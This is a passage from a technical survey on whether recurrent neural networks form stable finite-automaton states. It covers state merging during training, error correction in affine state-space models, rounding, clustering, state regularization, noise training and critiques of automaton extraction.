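In the networks of Zeng and colleagues, different automaton states merged as the input got longer. Merging can also make a network work. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied hidden states that merge during training because they represent the same automaton state.

Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network on the parity task, using all binary strings of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 in total. The network had 100 hidden units with the ReLU activation function, and its initial weights were small. They added no noise and no penalty on large weights, so any tendency to form stable states had to come from gradient descent itself.

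Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. They treated each string's hidden vector as a state, and counted two vectors as the same state if they were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of all the vectors. Early in training, the automaton had few states and gave random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree, in which the network had memorized the answer to each training string separately. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and the network's error on longer strings dropped at all lengths at once. The error also went to zero on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times the training length.

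The final automaton had far more than two states, but the extra ones were redundant, and minimization reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

Their explanation for the mergers starts from continuity. Suppose two strings lead to nearby hidden states that need the same outputs on every continuation, and the network already gives the right output for one of them. Nearby hidden states get similar outputs, so gradient descent can correct the other string by moving its hidden state towards the first. Van Rossem and Saxe turned this into a model in which training can freely adjust the two hidden states and the outputs after each of their N shared continuations. In the model, the two states end up in exactly the same place only if the training data require the same outputs from both on every continuation and

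N × G^(n − m) > C

Here m is the length of the shorter of the two strings and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G is the average factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Since G is less than 1, the left side grows as m increases. If G were 0.5, one more symbol in the shorter string would double the left side. Mergers therefore require enough training data, small initial weights and strings that are not too short.

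The role of G connects this to the random networks in which Kolen found clusters without training. In this model, the initial shrinking brings hidden states close enough for training to join those that belong together.

The experiments fit the model fairly well. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every possible future output, and states merged only when both strings exceeded a certain length. Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of data and the scale of the initial weights, and found a sharp boundary where accuracy on 30 test strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100%. All the networks on both sides of the boundary had learned their training sets, so one could not have told from the training results alone which ones had formed a finite automaton. The same pattern appeared with the tanh activation function and with randomly generated automata of up to seven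 states.

These experiments count two states as merged when the distance between them is below a cutoff, but Kolen objected that close states can still diverge. The length test largely answers this objection for parity. If a gap the size of the cutoff grew by even 0.1% at each step, it would be about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 symbols, far larger than the spread of the hidden states. Gaps that affect the output therefore cannot have been growing steadily at anything like that rate.

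The test is weaker on long runs of one symbol, where the networks of Tiňo and colleagues failed. Van Rossem and Saxe drew their validation strings of 50 symbols at random. If they drew the longest strings the same way, even a string of 10,000 symbols would usually contain no run of more than about 14 identical symbols. The test would therefore almost certainly miss a loop that fails after 40 repetitions.

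It is hard to say exactly why the parity networks succeeded where those of Zeng and colleagues failed. The parity networks had at least twenty times as many hidden units, and their training data contained every string up to the maximum length. Zeng and colleagues counted a network as trained once each output was within 0.2 of its target. In the parity experiments, mergers occurred only when the training error was nearly zero, so Zeng and colleagues may have stopped training some of their networks too soon. But longer training is not always better, since it can also destroy an attractor, as happened at pass 322.

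### Updates that cannot correct errors

The networks so far pass each weighted sum through a function such as the sigmoid, tanh or ReLU. Many recent recurrent models leave this function out of the update that carries their memory. They include state-space models such as Mamba and various linear recurrent networks, whose update has the form

h(t) = A(x) h(t−1) + b(x)

The matrix A and the vector b depend on the input symbol x, not on the current hidden state, so the update is affine. A computer can combine many affine updates in parallel, which makes training on long sequences much more efficient.

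Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that an affine update cannot both preserve its states exactly and correct errors between them. Take any input that returns every automaton state to itself, such as aa in the parity language. Let p and q be the hidden vectors for "even" and "odd", and let F be the combined update for aa, with matrix M. Since F leaves p and q where they are,

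M(p − q) = F(p) − F(q) = p − q

The matrix therefore leaves the direction from one state to the other unchanged. If an error moves the hidden state a tenth of the way from "even" to "odd", it will still be a tenth of the way there after one more aa or a thousand more.

The one-unit parity network with weights of 6 avoids this problem because its update stretches distances between states near 0.5 and shrinks them near its two stable values. An affine update stretches or shrinks distances in the same way everywhere, so it can have at most one attractor for each symbol. By Casey's theorem, a network that computes parity needs two attractors for b.

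An affine model can still keep its states distinct far beyond its training length if its errors are small enough. A trained model makes a small error in each cycle, and the errors along the direction that separates two states add up. If they average e per cycle in the same direction and the states are a distance s apart, the model confuses the states after about s/(2e) cycles. With s = 1 and e = 0.001, that is 500 cycles. Halving the error doubles the number of cycles, whereas halving the starting distance from the saddle added only four steps.

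Chung and colleagues tested this on three tasks. One was parity, another was counting modulo 6, and the third was keeping track of how three objects are ordered after a series of rearrangements. The ordering task has six states, like counting modulo 6, but the order of the inputs matters. Training started with sequences of two symbols and worked up to 60, with a target after every symbol. The table shows the greatest length, up to 1,000, at which selected models still had at least 90% accuracy, taking the better of a one-layer and a two-layer version:

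| Model | Update | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Ordering three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | 60 | 60 | not learned |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Negative Mamba | affine | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Token-gated RNN | affine | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| tanh RNN | depends on the state | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | depends on the state | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

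The tanh RNN is the oldest design in the table and is similar to the first-order networks of the early 1990s. The token-gated and state-gated networks differ mainly in whether the current hidden state influences the gate, which scales the memory at each step. Letting the hidden state influence the gate raised the longest successful length on counting modulo 6 from 400 to at least 1,000.

The figures are the best from 81 training runs for each model, task and depth, so they overstate the typical performance of models whose results vary widely between runs. The two-layer token-gated network reached 1,000 on the ordering task in its best run, but averaged only 467 over three random starts with the same settings. The tanh and state-gated networks reached 1,000 from every start.

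Parity is a weak test of error correction, since several affine models reach 1,000 on it without correcting errors. If "even" is 1, "odd" is −1, and each a multiplies the hidden value by −1, an error of 0.1 changes sign with every a but never grows or shrinks. The model keeps answering correctly because 1.1 and 0.9 are both well above zero. More states leave less room for such errors. If states are spaced evenly around a circle, each is half as far from the nearest boundary with six states as with two. Long parity tests are also limited evidence about other networks, which may answer correctly for thousands of symbols without correcting any errors. Van Rossem and Saxe's ReLU network is at least of a kind that could correct them.

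Chung and colleagues measured correction directly by adding a small random disturbance to the hidden state at step 20 on the ordering task and comparing the run with an undisturbed one. In the tanh network, the median disturbance had shrunk to about five millionths of its original size by step 1,000. In Negative Mamba, it was still at 47% by step 100. Negative Mamba shrinks its whole memory over time, including the differences between states, so even that reduction did not selectively remove the disturbance.

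By step 500, the token-gated network had enlarged the disturbance by a factor of about 400 billion, but its accuracy at that length was still at least 90% because the distances between its states had also grown. Accuracy depends on how large the spread within each state is compared with the separation between states.

Chung and colleagues measured how far clusters had merged over time by dividing the average distance of hidden states from their own cluster's centre by the smallest distance between two centres. At a ratio of 0.5, a typical error reaches halfway to the nearest other state. Across 107 runs on the ordering task, the time at which a model's ratio crossed 0.5 strongly predicted the length at which it later failed, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. At the failure point, the median ratio was 0.97, so the spread was about as large as the separation. In two of the affine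 models they examined in detail, most of the error at first lay in directions that did not separate the states, then shifted into the separating directions near the point of failure.

A related problem appears in looped language models, which repeat the same layers to give longer tasks more computation. *PAR* (2026) identifies drift of the hidden state as one of two reasons these models fail on longer tasks, and counters it by rescaling the state to its original size at each loop. Rescaling alone may not be enough. When Chung and colleagues used rescaling in place of tanh, the network did not learn the ordering task, probably because rescaling treats all states alike and cannot pull a hidden state towards the nearest correct one.

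Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, have no recurrent hidden state, but they also struggle with long inputs. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) presents evidence that they tend to learn a separate solution for each length, whereas recurrent networks share one solution across lengths. In tests by Chung and colleagues, a transformer learned parity and counting up to 60 symbols but not beyond.

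An update that depends on the hidden state makes correction possible but does not guarantee it. The sigmoid networks of Zeng and colleagues had such an update, and nearly all failed, some on strings of only 50 symbols. The successful tanh networks had many more units, a target after every symbol and thousands of new training strings at each stage. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time. Van Rossem and Saxe did vary the amount of data and the initial weights. On parity, either one could determine whether a network formed a finite automaton or only memorized its training strings.

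## Training and building networks whose states stay stable

Ordinary training often produces networks that lose their states on long inputs. Since 1993, researchers have tried to prevent this in several ways. Some build a correction into the network that rounds the hidden state or pulls it towards a fixed list of values. Others keep the usual state update and add noise or a penalty during training to discourage unstable solutions. A built-in correction can guarantee stability in advance, whereas a network trained with noise has to be tested.

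### Rounding the hidden state

After 14 of their 15 networks failed on long strings, Zeng and colleagues considered replacing each hidden unit's sigmoid with a threshold, which outputs 1 above a cutoff and 0 below it. Small errors would then not build up, because every step would remove them. But gradient descent cannot train such a network, because it adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the network's error, and a small change usually doesn't alter a threshold's output.

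They then trained a network normally and added the rounding afterwards, on the connections that carry the hidden values to the next step. Accuracy on the training set fell from 100% to 85%, and was even lower on longer strings. Ordinary training does not ensure that the clusters fall on either side of a particular cutoff. If one state settled near 0.6 and another near 0.9, for example, a cutoff at 0.5 would round both to the same value.

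The version that worked includes the rounding in both training and testing. Each unit computes its sigmoid value h as usual, then passes on

D(h) = 0.8 if h ≥ 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise

Zeng and colleagues train their network using the sigmoid's slope in place of the threshold's, and call the result a pseudo-gradient. The sigmoid's slope is h(1 − h), where h is its output. This is 0.25 at the cutoff but only about 0.01 when h is 0.99. Training therefore makes its largest changes to units close to switching, where a small change in the weights is most likely to alter the rounded value.

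This kind of rounding would make the parity network with halved weights stable. From 0.8, reading b gives σ(3 × 0.8 − 1.5) = 0.71, which rounds to 0.8, and reading a gives 0.29, which rounds to 0.2. From 0.2, reading b gives 0.29 and reading a gives 0.71. "Even" and "odd" therefore stay at 0.8 and 0.2 however long the input is, and only a disturbance of more than 0.2 to the sigmoid value could change one into the other.

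A rounded network with four hidden units has at most 2^4 = 16 hidden states, so it is a finite automaton, and the analyst can list its states without choosing a grid or a number of clusters. On Tomita grammar 4, the network used six of the sixteen states, and minimization reduced them to the correct four-state DFA. That network learned in 27 passes through the data, compared with 52 for the unrounded one, but on average rounded networks needed about 30% more passes. These counts are not quite comparable, because training stopped for a rounded network only when it made no errors, but for an unrounded network once its outputs were within 0.2 of their targets.

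Restricting each unit to two values seems to reduce the network's capacity. Zeng and colleagues reply that unrounded networks may at first tell states apart better, but this ability deteriorates as the string gets longer and eventually falls to zero. They add that a rounded network that has learned the state machine will classify strings of every length correctly. This is true only if it has learned the right machine. Rounding guarantees that the network behaves like some fixed automaton, but if the training strings fit a wrong rule, the network may apply that rule just as reliably.

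### Clustering during training

Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, criticised rounding hidden states either after training or during it. If an analyst rounds only after training, the hidden states may not lie in natural clusters. Rounding during training makes the error jump at some weight settings and stay flat around others, so gradient descent needs heuristics such as the pseudo-gradient. Their network, DOLCE (dynamic on-line clustering and state extraction), learns where its states should be and rounds only gently at first.

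DOLCE assumes that each hidden vector h is really one of a finite number of true states, c_1 to c_T, blurred by noise because the weights are still inaccurate. The noise around state i is Gaussian with width w_i, and q_i is the prior probability of that state. With N hidden units, the probability that h came from state i is proportional to

q_i × w_i^(−N) × exp(−|h − c_i|² / (2w_i²))

The network scales these numbers so that they add up to 1, then replaces h with the average of the true states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is one hidden unit and two equally likely states, at 0.2 and 0.8. A hidden value of 0.6 then becomes:

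| Width of the noise | Probability of the state at 0.8 | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.80 |

DOLCE makes the squared widths proportional to the training error, so the correction becomes sharper as the network learns. As the error approaches zero, the correction approaches exact rounding. Training also adjusts the positions, widths and probabilities of the states by gradient descent. The researcher starts with more states than the task needs, and a penalty favors concentrating the probability on a few of them.

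Das and Mozer tested DOLCE on Tomita's languages, using 50 to 150 training strings with a maximum length between 5 and 10 symbols. They compared it with an ordinary network, one rounded after training, and one rounded rigidly during training, like that of Zeng and colleagues. DOLCE made fewer errors than these on 3,000 new strings, averaged over ten runs. It did best when training moved the clusters to reduce the network's errors, and less well when a separate algorithm placed them without regard to those errors. Das and Mozer do not break down the errors by string length, so their results are evidence that DOLCE generalizes better, but not direct evidence that its states last.

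### State-regularized networks

Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the idea to GRUs and LSTMs. Their network learns k centroids, s_1 to s_k, together with its weights. At each step, the ordinary update produces a vector u, and the network computes a probability for each centroid:

α_i = exp(u · s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u · s_j / τ)

The new hidden state is the average of the centroids, weighted by these probabilities. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the probabilities are. When τ is close to zero, almost all the probability goes to a single centroid.

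Wang and Niepert prove that as τ approaches zero, a network of this kind behaves like a DFA whose states are the centroids. The theorem covers GRUs but not LSTMs, which also carry information in a memory cell. The main experiments used τ = 1, at which the hidden state can in principle be any mixture of the centroids, so the theorem does not guarantee that it stays discrete.

Training can still make the choice of centroid sharp at τ = 1. With one hidden unit and two centroids at s and −s, the average is s × tanh(su/τ), so increasing s has much the same effect as lowering the temperature τ. In a GRU trained on Tomita grammar 1, nearly all the probability went to one centroid at each step, for every temperature up to 1.

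To test extraction, Wang and Niepert first trained ordinary GRUs with 100 units on the Tomita grammars. If a GRU reached 100% training accuracy within an hour, they also trained a regularized version with 50 centroids. The GRUs met this condition on grammars 1 to 4 and 7, and Wang and Niepert extracted the correct minimal DFA from all five regularized networks. Each regularized network used only as many centroids as its DFA had states. The results don't cover grammars 5 and 6, in which every symbol changes the automaton's state and the network has to keep count across the whole string. The extraction method also keeps only the most frequent transitions, so it would hide any conflicts that remained.

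Rounding an LSTM's hidden state does not limit its memory cell, and Wang and Niepert used this to train networks on balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can recognise at every depth. They also added peepholes, connections that let the LSTM's gates read the memory cell. After training on 22,286 strings nested up to five deep, an ordinary LSTM misclassified 54% of strings nested 20 deep, and a regularized LSTM without peepholes did no better. Regularization and peepholes together reduced the error to 2%. In a small network they examined, the hidden state had two main values, one for accepting and one for rejecting, while the memory cell tracked the depth. The parentheses experiment did not include an LSTM with peepholes alone, but a similar experiment on palindromes did. For palindromes of up to 500 symbols, peepholes alone reduced the error from 48% to 42%, and adding regularization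 reduced it to 30%.

Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, compared the weighted average with two methods that pick a single centroid at each step. They used LSTMs with peepholes to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels read one at a time:

| Hidden state | Error on reviews | Error on digits |
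|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| Average of the centroids | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Most probable centroid | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| Centroid drawn at random | 11.0% | 6.7% |

Averaging the centroids improved on the ordinary network, but both methods that use a single centroid did worse than the ordinary network. The versions most like a finite automaton were therefore the least accurate on realistic data. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert also tried a regularized GRU, which the theorem does cover, but it did worse than the regularized LSTMs with peepholes and failed to converge on the digits in the same number of passes through the data.

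### Training with noise

Oliva and Lago-Fernández, in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, cite *Fool's Gold* and set out to test whether learned states are stable. Their network has 20 tanh units and no centroids or rounding. The only change to the update is a noise term:

h(t) = tanh( W h(t−1) + V x(t) + b + X(t) ∘ h(t−1) )

X(t) contains a new random number for each unit at every step, usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The symbol ∘ multiplies each random number by the previous value of its unit. The noise therefore acts like a random change in the weight of each unit's connection to itself.

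Tanh is steep near zero and almost flat far from it, so a unit can protect its output from noise by receiving a large positive or negative input. This table shows the effect of a disturbance that lowers the input by 1:

| Input to tanh | Output without noise | Output after the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.762 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.964 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.9993 |

When classifying strings depends on a unit's value, training can make that value reliable by pushing it close to 1 or −1, which is called saturation. Saturation also creates flat regions around stable values, where small errors shrink, as in the parity network with weights of 6.

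The training also used L1 regularization, a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. Units that the network does not need then have outputs close to zero. Ordinary noise would push these units towards saturation, which works against the penalty. Multiplying the noise by the unit's previous value avoids this conflict, because a unit at zero receives no noise.

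Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained such networks on the seven Tomita grammars, parity, and the strings that start with b and end with a. They also trained networks to add numbers in base 2 and base 4, one digit at a time. The strings came in a continuous stream, with the symbol $ marking the end of each, and the network had to give an answer after every symbol. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training and validation data, and their hidden states formed compact clusters.

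On Tomita grammar 3, only four of the 20 units were active, each with values close to 1 or −1. They produced eight patterns, each a separate cluster. A given symbol led from every point in a cluster to the same next cluster, so there were no conflicting transitions to discard. Minimization reduced the eight states to five, the number in the smallest DFA for this language. The network for base 4 addition had six active units and 14 clusters. Only one of those six units fed back into the hidden layer, presumably to store the carry, which is the only information needed from one digit to the next.

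Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) report in *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* that noise also pushes units towards two values in a different design, with a feed-forward layer on top of the recurrent one.

### The million-symbol test

The training strings were at most 100 symbols long. To test whether the states would last, Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained 20 networks on each problem and ran each one on 100 strings of a million symbols. They plot the results for two languages, Tomita grammar 3 and the strings that start with b and end with a. Their networks stayed at 100% accuracy on both. An LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on Tomita grammar 3, and much earlier on the other language, which requires the network to retain the first symbol for the whole string. The LSTM differs from their networks in architecture as well as noise, so the comparison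 cannot show how much of the difference in accuracy is due to noise.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández do not say whether the noise was still on during this test. They label the curve "noisy RNN (ν = 1.0)", where ν is the noise level, but the label could refer only to training. The difference matters because normally distributed noise is occasionally very large. If a saturated unit receives an input of size m, noise reverses the sign of its output whenever it exceeds m in the opposite direction:

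| Size of the input, m | Average number of symbols between reversals |
|---|---|
| 3 | 740 |
| 4 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 million |
| 6 | 1 billion |

For each language, the test covered 20 × 100 × 1,000,000 symbols, or 2 billion. With the noise on, a unit that stored the first symbol with an input of size 5 would have reversed about 570 times, and one with an input of size 6 about twice. Training was unlikely to produce inputs that large, because a reversal every few million symbols would almost never occur in strings of at most 100 symbols, and L1 regularization penalizes large weights. The noise was therefore probably off during the test. In that case, the test shows that the networks withstand rounding errors over a million symbols, but not that they withstand the noise they were trained with. By the theorem of Maass and Sontag, no network could recognize these languages reliably at every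 string length under ordinary Gaussian noise.

The test on Tomita grammar 3 may also be easier than the length of its strings suggests. Once a completed odd run of b's has followed an odd run of a's, the string can never be accepted again. If the long strings were random, with a and b equally likely, fewer than one in 100,000 would avoid this for the first 100 symbols. The network would then only have to stay in a single rejecting state for nearly the whole test. The language of strings that start with b and end with a is a better test of memory, because the network must remember whether the first symbol was a or b. But if these strings were random too, they would contain few long runs of one symbol, so the test would have the same gap as van Rossem and Saxe's parity tests.

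### Recovery from disturbances

Oliva and Lago-Fernández's other test measures error correction directly. They set the hidden state to the centre of a cluster, added random noise, and followed the network as it read new symbols. In an illustrated case from Tomita grammar 3, they repeated this 1,000 times. The disturbed states at first formed a wide cloud, with some values outside the range tanh can produce, but converged on the centre of the correct cluster within two symbols. This was an easy case because the first symbol was $, which resets the network for a new string.

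They then tested every string of five symbols from every starting cluster, with disturbances of size 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The average distance from the correct cluster centre fell almost to zero within a few steps, on both Tomita grammar 3 and base 4 addition. These disturbances are small compared with the distance between clusters, since changing a saturated unit from −1 to 1 moves it by 2. A much larger disturbance could put the network in another state, and the update has no mechanism for detecting that this state is wrong.

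Showing that a network's state recovers within a few steps can be stronger evidence of stability than a million correct answers, because it may be possible to extend the result to strings of every length. Suppose a tanh unit represents a state by a value near 1, and reading a b replaces h with tanh(3h). Any value between 0.9 and 1 then becomes a value between 0.991 and 0.995. This is within the original range, so the same argument applies to every later b. The state therefore survives any number of b's, even if a disturbance of up to 0.09 follows each one.

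The same proof would work for a whole network if an analyst could draw a region around each cluster and show that every symbol takes each region inside the correct next one. The network for Tomita grammar 3 has eight clusters and three symbols, so the analyst would have 24 cases to check. Oliva and Lago-Fernández sampled points instead of proving this for whole regions, so their result is strong experimental evidence but not a guarantee. The result is also limited to small automata, so it does not show whether noise would help a network learn an automaton with hundreds of states.

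### Training networks to produce transducers

Ginn and colleagues modify the training of a recurrent network to make it easier to extract a finite-state transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads input. They train the network to predict the next output symbol at each position from its hidden state and the next input symbol, just as the state and input determine the output of a transducer's transition. They also penalize the spectral norm of the weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A smaller norm limits how fast differences between hidden states can grow, so the penalty works against the sensitivity that Kolen described.

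Ginn and colleagues expected this to encourage attracting fixed points, and they report that it made extraction more robust. But if the penalty is so strong that every update shrinks all distances, the network gradually loses everything except the most recent symbols. When the task is to inflect a word, the network reads grammatical tags such as "third person" and "singular" first and must retain them until the end of the word. The loss must therefore be slow, although most words are short enough for this not to matter.

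They compared the extracted transducers with those of OSTIA, a classical algorithm that builds a tree from the training examples and merges its states, and with a variant of OSTIA. The table shows accuracy on words that were not in the training data:

| Task | Datasets | Accuracy of the extracted transducers | Datasets on which they beat both versions of OSTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflecting words | 22 | 38% to 99% | 21 |
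| Converting spelling to pronunciation | 15 | 6% to 60% | 15 |
| Modernizing historical spelling | 7 | 21% to 80% | 4 |

On Cebuano and Tajik inflection, the extracted transducers were as accurate as ones linguistics students wrote by hand. On Tagalog they reached only 38% accuracy, compared with 78% for the handwritten transducer. Pronunciation is difficult to predict because it often depends on later letters. The c in "cat" and the c in "cent" sound different, but a network reading left to right has to output a sound for the c before it reaches the vowel.

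Accurate transducers were not always easy to read. The extracted transducer for Cebuano has 280 states, whereas the handwritten one has 30. The new training objective may not have been essential, because in tests on a few of the datasets it had no consistent advantage over training the network to classify strings or to predict the next pair of input and output symbols. Ginn and colleagues discard the network after extraction, so they evaluate the transducers on new words and do not need to test whether the network's states would remain stable on long inputs.

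### The objection that these networks are finite-state by design

Kolen discussed two of these remedies at the end of *Fool's Gold*. He saw little need to train the rounded network of Zeng and colleagues, because tractable algorithms for learning regular languages, such as Angluin's L*, already existed. He also argued that the network's hidden states gather at a few points because the threshold allows no others, just as a digital circuit "clusters" its states, so this "self-clustering" was not a discovery about learning. He said DOLCE moved the clustering algorithm from the analysis into the training.

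Whether direct algorithms make the networks unnecessary depends on the data. L* needs a teacher that can answer questions about any string, whereas Zeng and colleagues had only a fixed set of labelled examples. Other exact algorithms can learn from such a set, but *DeepDFA* notes that they need a lot of computation and cannot handle errors in the training data, which recurrent networks tolerate. Ginn and colleagues' results support this point. Even their optimized version of OSTIA could take nearly 100 days on the largest datasets, so they stopped it after one day, and it was usually much less accurate than their own method.

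This reply is a weaker defence of the networks Kolen was criticising. Training a rounded network stops only when it classifies every example correctly, and Das and Mozer likewise assume that all training labels are correct. A single wrong label would therefore either prevent training from finishing or force the network to learn the mistake. Their experiments also used languages with only a few states, for which a direct algorithm would be a reasonable choice.

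Kolen is right about design, so a rounded network is no evidence that ordinary training produces discrete states. But his comparison with a digital circuit can also support rounding as a remedy. A circuit runs on continuous voltages, and engineers treat it as a finite-state machine because they designed it to restore each signal to one of two levels. Zeng and colleagues gave their network the same property, so an automaton extracted from it describes exactly what it will do on inputs of any length. Omlin and Giles later obtained a similar guarantee for sigmoid networks by choosing the weights by hand.

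If the automaton describes a network exactly, there may be little reason to keep the network. A bank that extracted such an automaton from a credit-scoring network could run the automaton instead, which would be cheaper and easier to check. Keeping the network makes more sense when it can do something the automaton cannot, as with the regularized LSTMs that count parentheses in a memory cell, but then the guarantee covers only part of the network.

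The noise-trained networks of Oliva and Lago-Fernández are less open to the criticism that they are finite-state by design. Their units can take any value between −1 and 1, so the clusters could have drifted or merged, and the tests could have detected it. The clusters' stability is therefore an experimental finding about what training can produce. But it applies to networks trained with noise, and most extraction studies analyse networks trained without it.

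## How far the analyst's choices shape the automaton

Kolen also argued that the researcher's bias turns a dynamical system into a finite automaton. An analyst who clusters hidden states has to decide how many clusters to use, which strings to record and what to count as an output. If the automaton came from these decisions, different decisions should produce different automata. Wang and colleagues tried to answer Kolen by testing how much these decisions matter.

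### Varying the clusters and the starting vector

Wang and colleagues trained second-order networks on the seven Tomita grammars, using strings of 3 to 15 symbols. For each grammar they trained ten networks, each with its own random starting vector. They then clustered each network's hidden states with k-means, once for each k from 3 to 15, which gave 130 automata per grammar. The test strings were also 3 to 15 symbols long, and an automaton counted as correct if it classified all of them correctly.

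On grammar 1, all 130 automata were correct. Grammar 3 had the lowest success rate, at 50%, and the average over the seven grammars was 75%.

Some of the failures were unavoidable. The smallest DFA for grammar 3 has five states, so three or four clusters are too few. The automaton that Wang and colleagues show for this grammar has six states, because it also rejects strings of fewer than three symbols, which the networks never saw in training. If six clusters are the minimum, three of the 13 settings had to fail, and the highest possible success rate was 77%.

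With k below 8, the automata for every grammar except 1 and 2 were inaccurate on average and varied widely. With larger values, accuracy rose and the variation shrank considerably. Network size also mattered. On grammar 3, no value of k worked for a network with five hidden units. Most values worked with more than 20 units, but above 25 units extraction succeeded only when k was larger than 8.

These results count against the strong form of Kolen's charge. The clustering procedure had no access to the target automaton, yet with enough clusters it usually found the same machine in ten separately trained networks. But the procedure also settles conflicting transitions by majority vote, and the divergence Kolen described would appear in those conflicts.

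### What random starting vectors test

Wang and colleagues conclude that extraction is very insensitive to the initial conditions of the hidden layer, meaning the vector from which a network starts reading each string. Kolen was concerned with whether any two nearby hidden states in a trained network stay close together as the network reads the same further symbols.

Each of the ten networks trained with its own starting vector, so its weights could adapt to that vector. The experiment shows that the choice of vector makes little difference to the automaton, which is a weaker claim than the one Kolen disputed. To test Kolen's claim, a researcher would take one trained network, shift its hidden state slightly, and feed the same symbols to the shifted and unshifted copies. Oliva and Lago-Fernández later did this with their noise-trained networks.

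The parity network with halved weights would pass the first test, because a cut at 0.5 gives the correct automaton from any starting value above 0.5. But it would fail the second test on a long enough string.

### Correct automata from networks that fail on long strings

Wang and colleagues also tested the networks and their automata on 100,000 strings of 200 symbols. The table shows the scores of the networks that had trained longest on three of the grammars:

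| Grammar | Passes through the data | Network, short strings | Network, 200 symbols | Automaton, 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.008 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 900 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The original table labels these figures as errors, but higher is clearly better. They are probably F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted strings that belong to the language with the share of the language's strings that the automaton accepts. An automaton that accepted everything would have an F1 score of 0.67 on grammar 5, where half of the test strings belong to the language, and 0.5 on grammar 6, where a third do. The automata that Wang and colleagues extracted before the networks had learned these two languages have exactly these scores.

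On this reading, the network could have scored 0.008 on grammar 4 without being wrong on 99% of strings. Very few strings of 200 symbols avoid 000, so accepting even a modest share of the strings that contain it makes the score very low. If one test string in a thousand belonged to the language, wrongly accepting 20% of the rest would lower the score to about 0.01.

The network for grammar 4 was still unreliable at this length, but the automaton extracted from it made no mistakes. Zeng and colleagues had found the same pattern in 1993. Extraction consistency is therefore not evidence that the network's own states remain stable.

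In another comparison, imperfect automata did better than their networks on long strings. Wang and colleagues trained two networks with nine hidden units to perfect accuracy on short strings from grammars 3 and 4, respectively. The extracted automata classified only 93% and 98% of the short test strings correctly. On strings of 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors as length increased, while the automata made fewer.

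Wang and colleagues suggest that automata might help networks handle long sequences, but their own explanation of the result makes it less impressive. As strings get longer, fewer of them belong to either language, and the faulty automata happened to reject most strings that don't belong. An automaton that rejected everything would also have done better on longer strings in this test.

### Ten seeds, four architectures and two methods

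In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024), Dave, Giles and colleagues compared clustering with L*, which builds an automaton by querying the network. They trained 3,600 small networks with four architectures: the LSTM, the GRU, a second-order network called O2RNN, and MIRNN, which approximates second-order connections with less computation. They used five sizes of each architecture and trained each size from ten seeds, which determine the random initial weights.

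Dave and colleagues trained networks on the seven Tomita grammars and four Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of 2, 3, 6 or 8 kinds. They also trained a second set of networks on the Tomita grammars and stopped training each one soon after its accuracy passed 85%.

When the networks had learned a Tomita grammar perfectly, the two methods produced similarly accurate automata. On the partly trained networks, L* was erratic. It produced more than 100 states on Tomita 5 and 6, whose smallest DFAs have four and three states, and it found no valid automaton for LSTMs and GRUs on Tomita 3 and 7. Clustering produced automata close to the correct size on the same networks.

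On the Dyck languages, Dave and colleagues report the standard deviation of the automata's accuracy across the ten seeds:

| Networks | L* | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| GRU and MIRNN | 16 to 22 points | 5 to 15 points |
| O2RNN | 0.5 to 3 points | 0.5 to 3 points |

Many of the automata that L* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs did no better than guessing. MIRNN, which approximates the second-order connections of O2RNN, was among the least consistent networks, so O2RNN's low spread is not a general property of second-order networks.

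Dave and colleagues call this spread "stability", but it measures how consistent extraction is across networks. Although their paper defines the stability of a state by how close a network stays to a fixed point when a symbol loops on that state, the figures in the table come from comparing the accuracy of automata extracted from different networks. A set of networks could score perfectly on this measure and still lose their states on long inputs.

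The spread also combines variation in the extraction with variation in the networks, because each new seed produces a new network. On Tomita 6, the standard deviation of the networks' own accuracy was about 16 points for LSTMs, 24 for GRUs and 26 for MIRNN, but zero for O2RNN. Some of those networks had evidently not learned the language. A faithful method should extract different automata from networks that behave differently, which will make its results look inconsistent.

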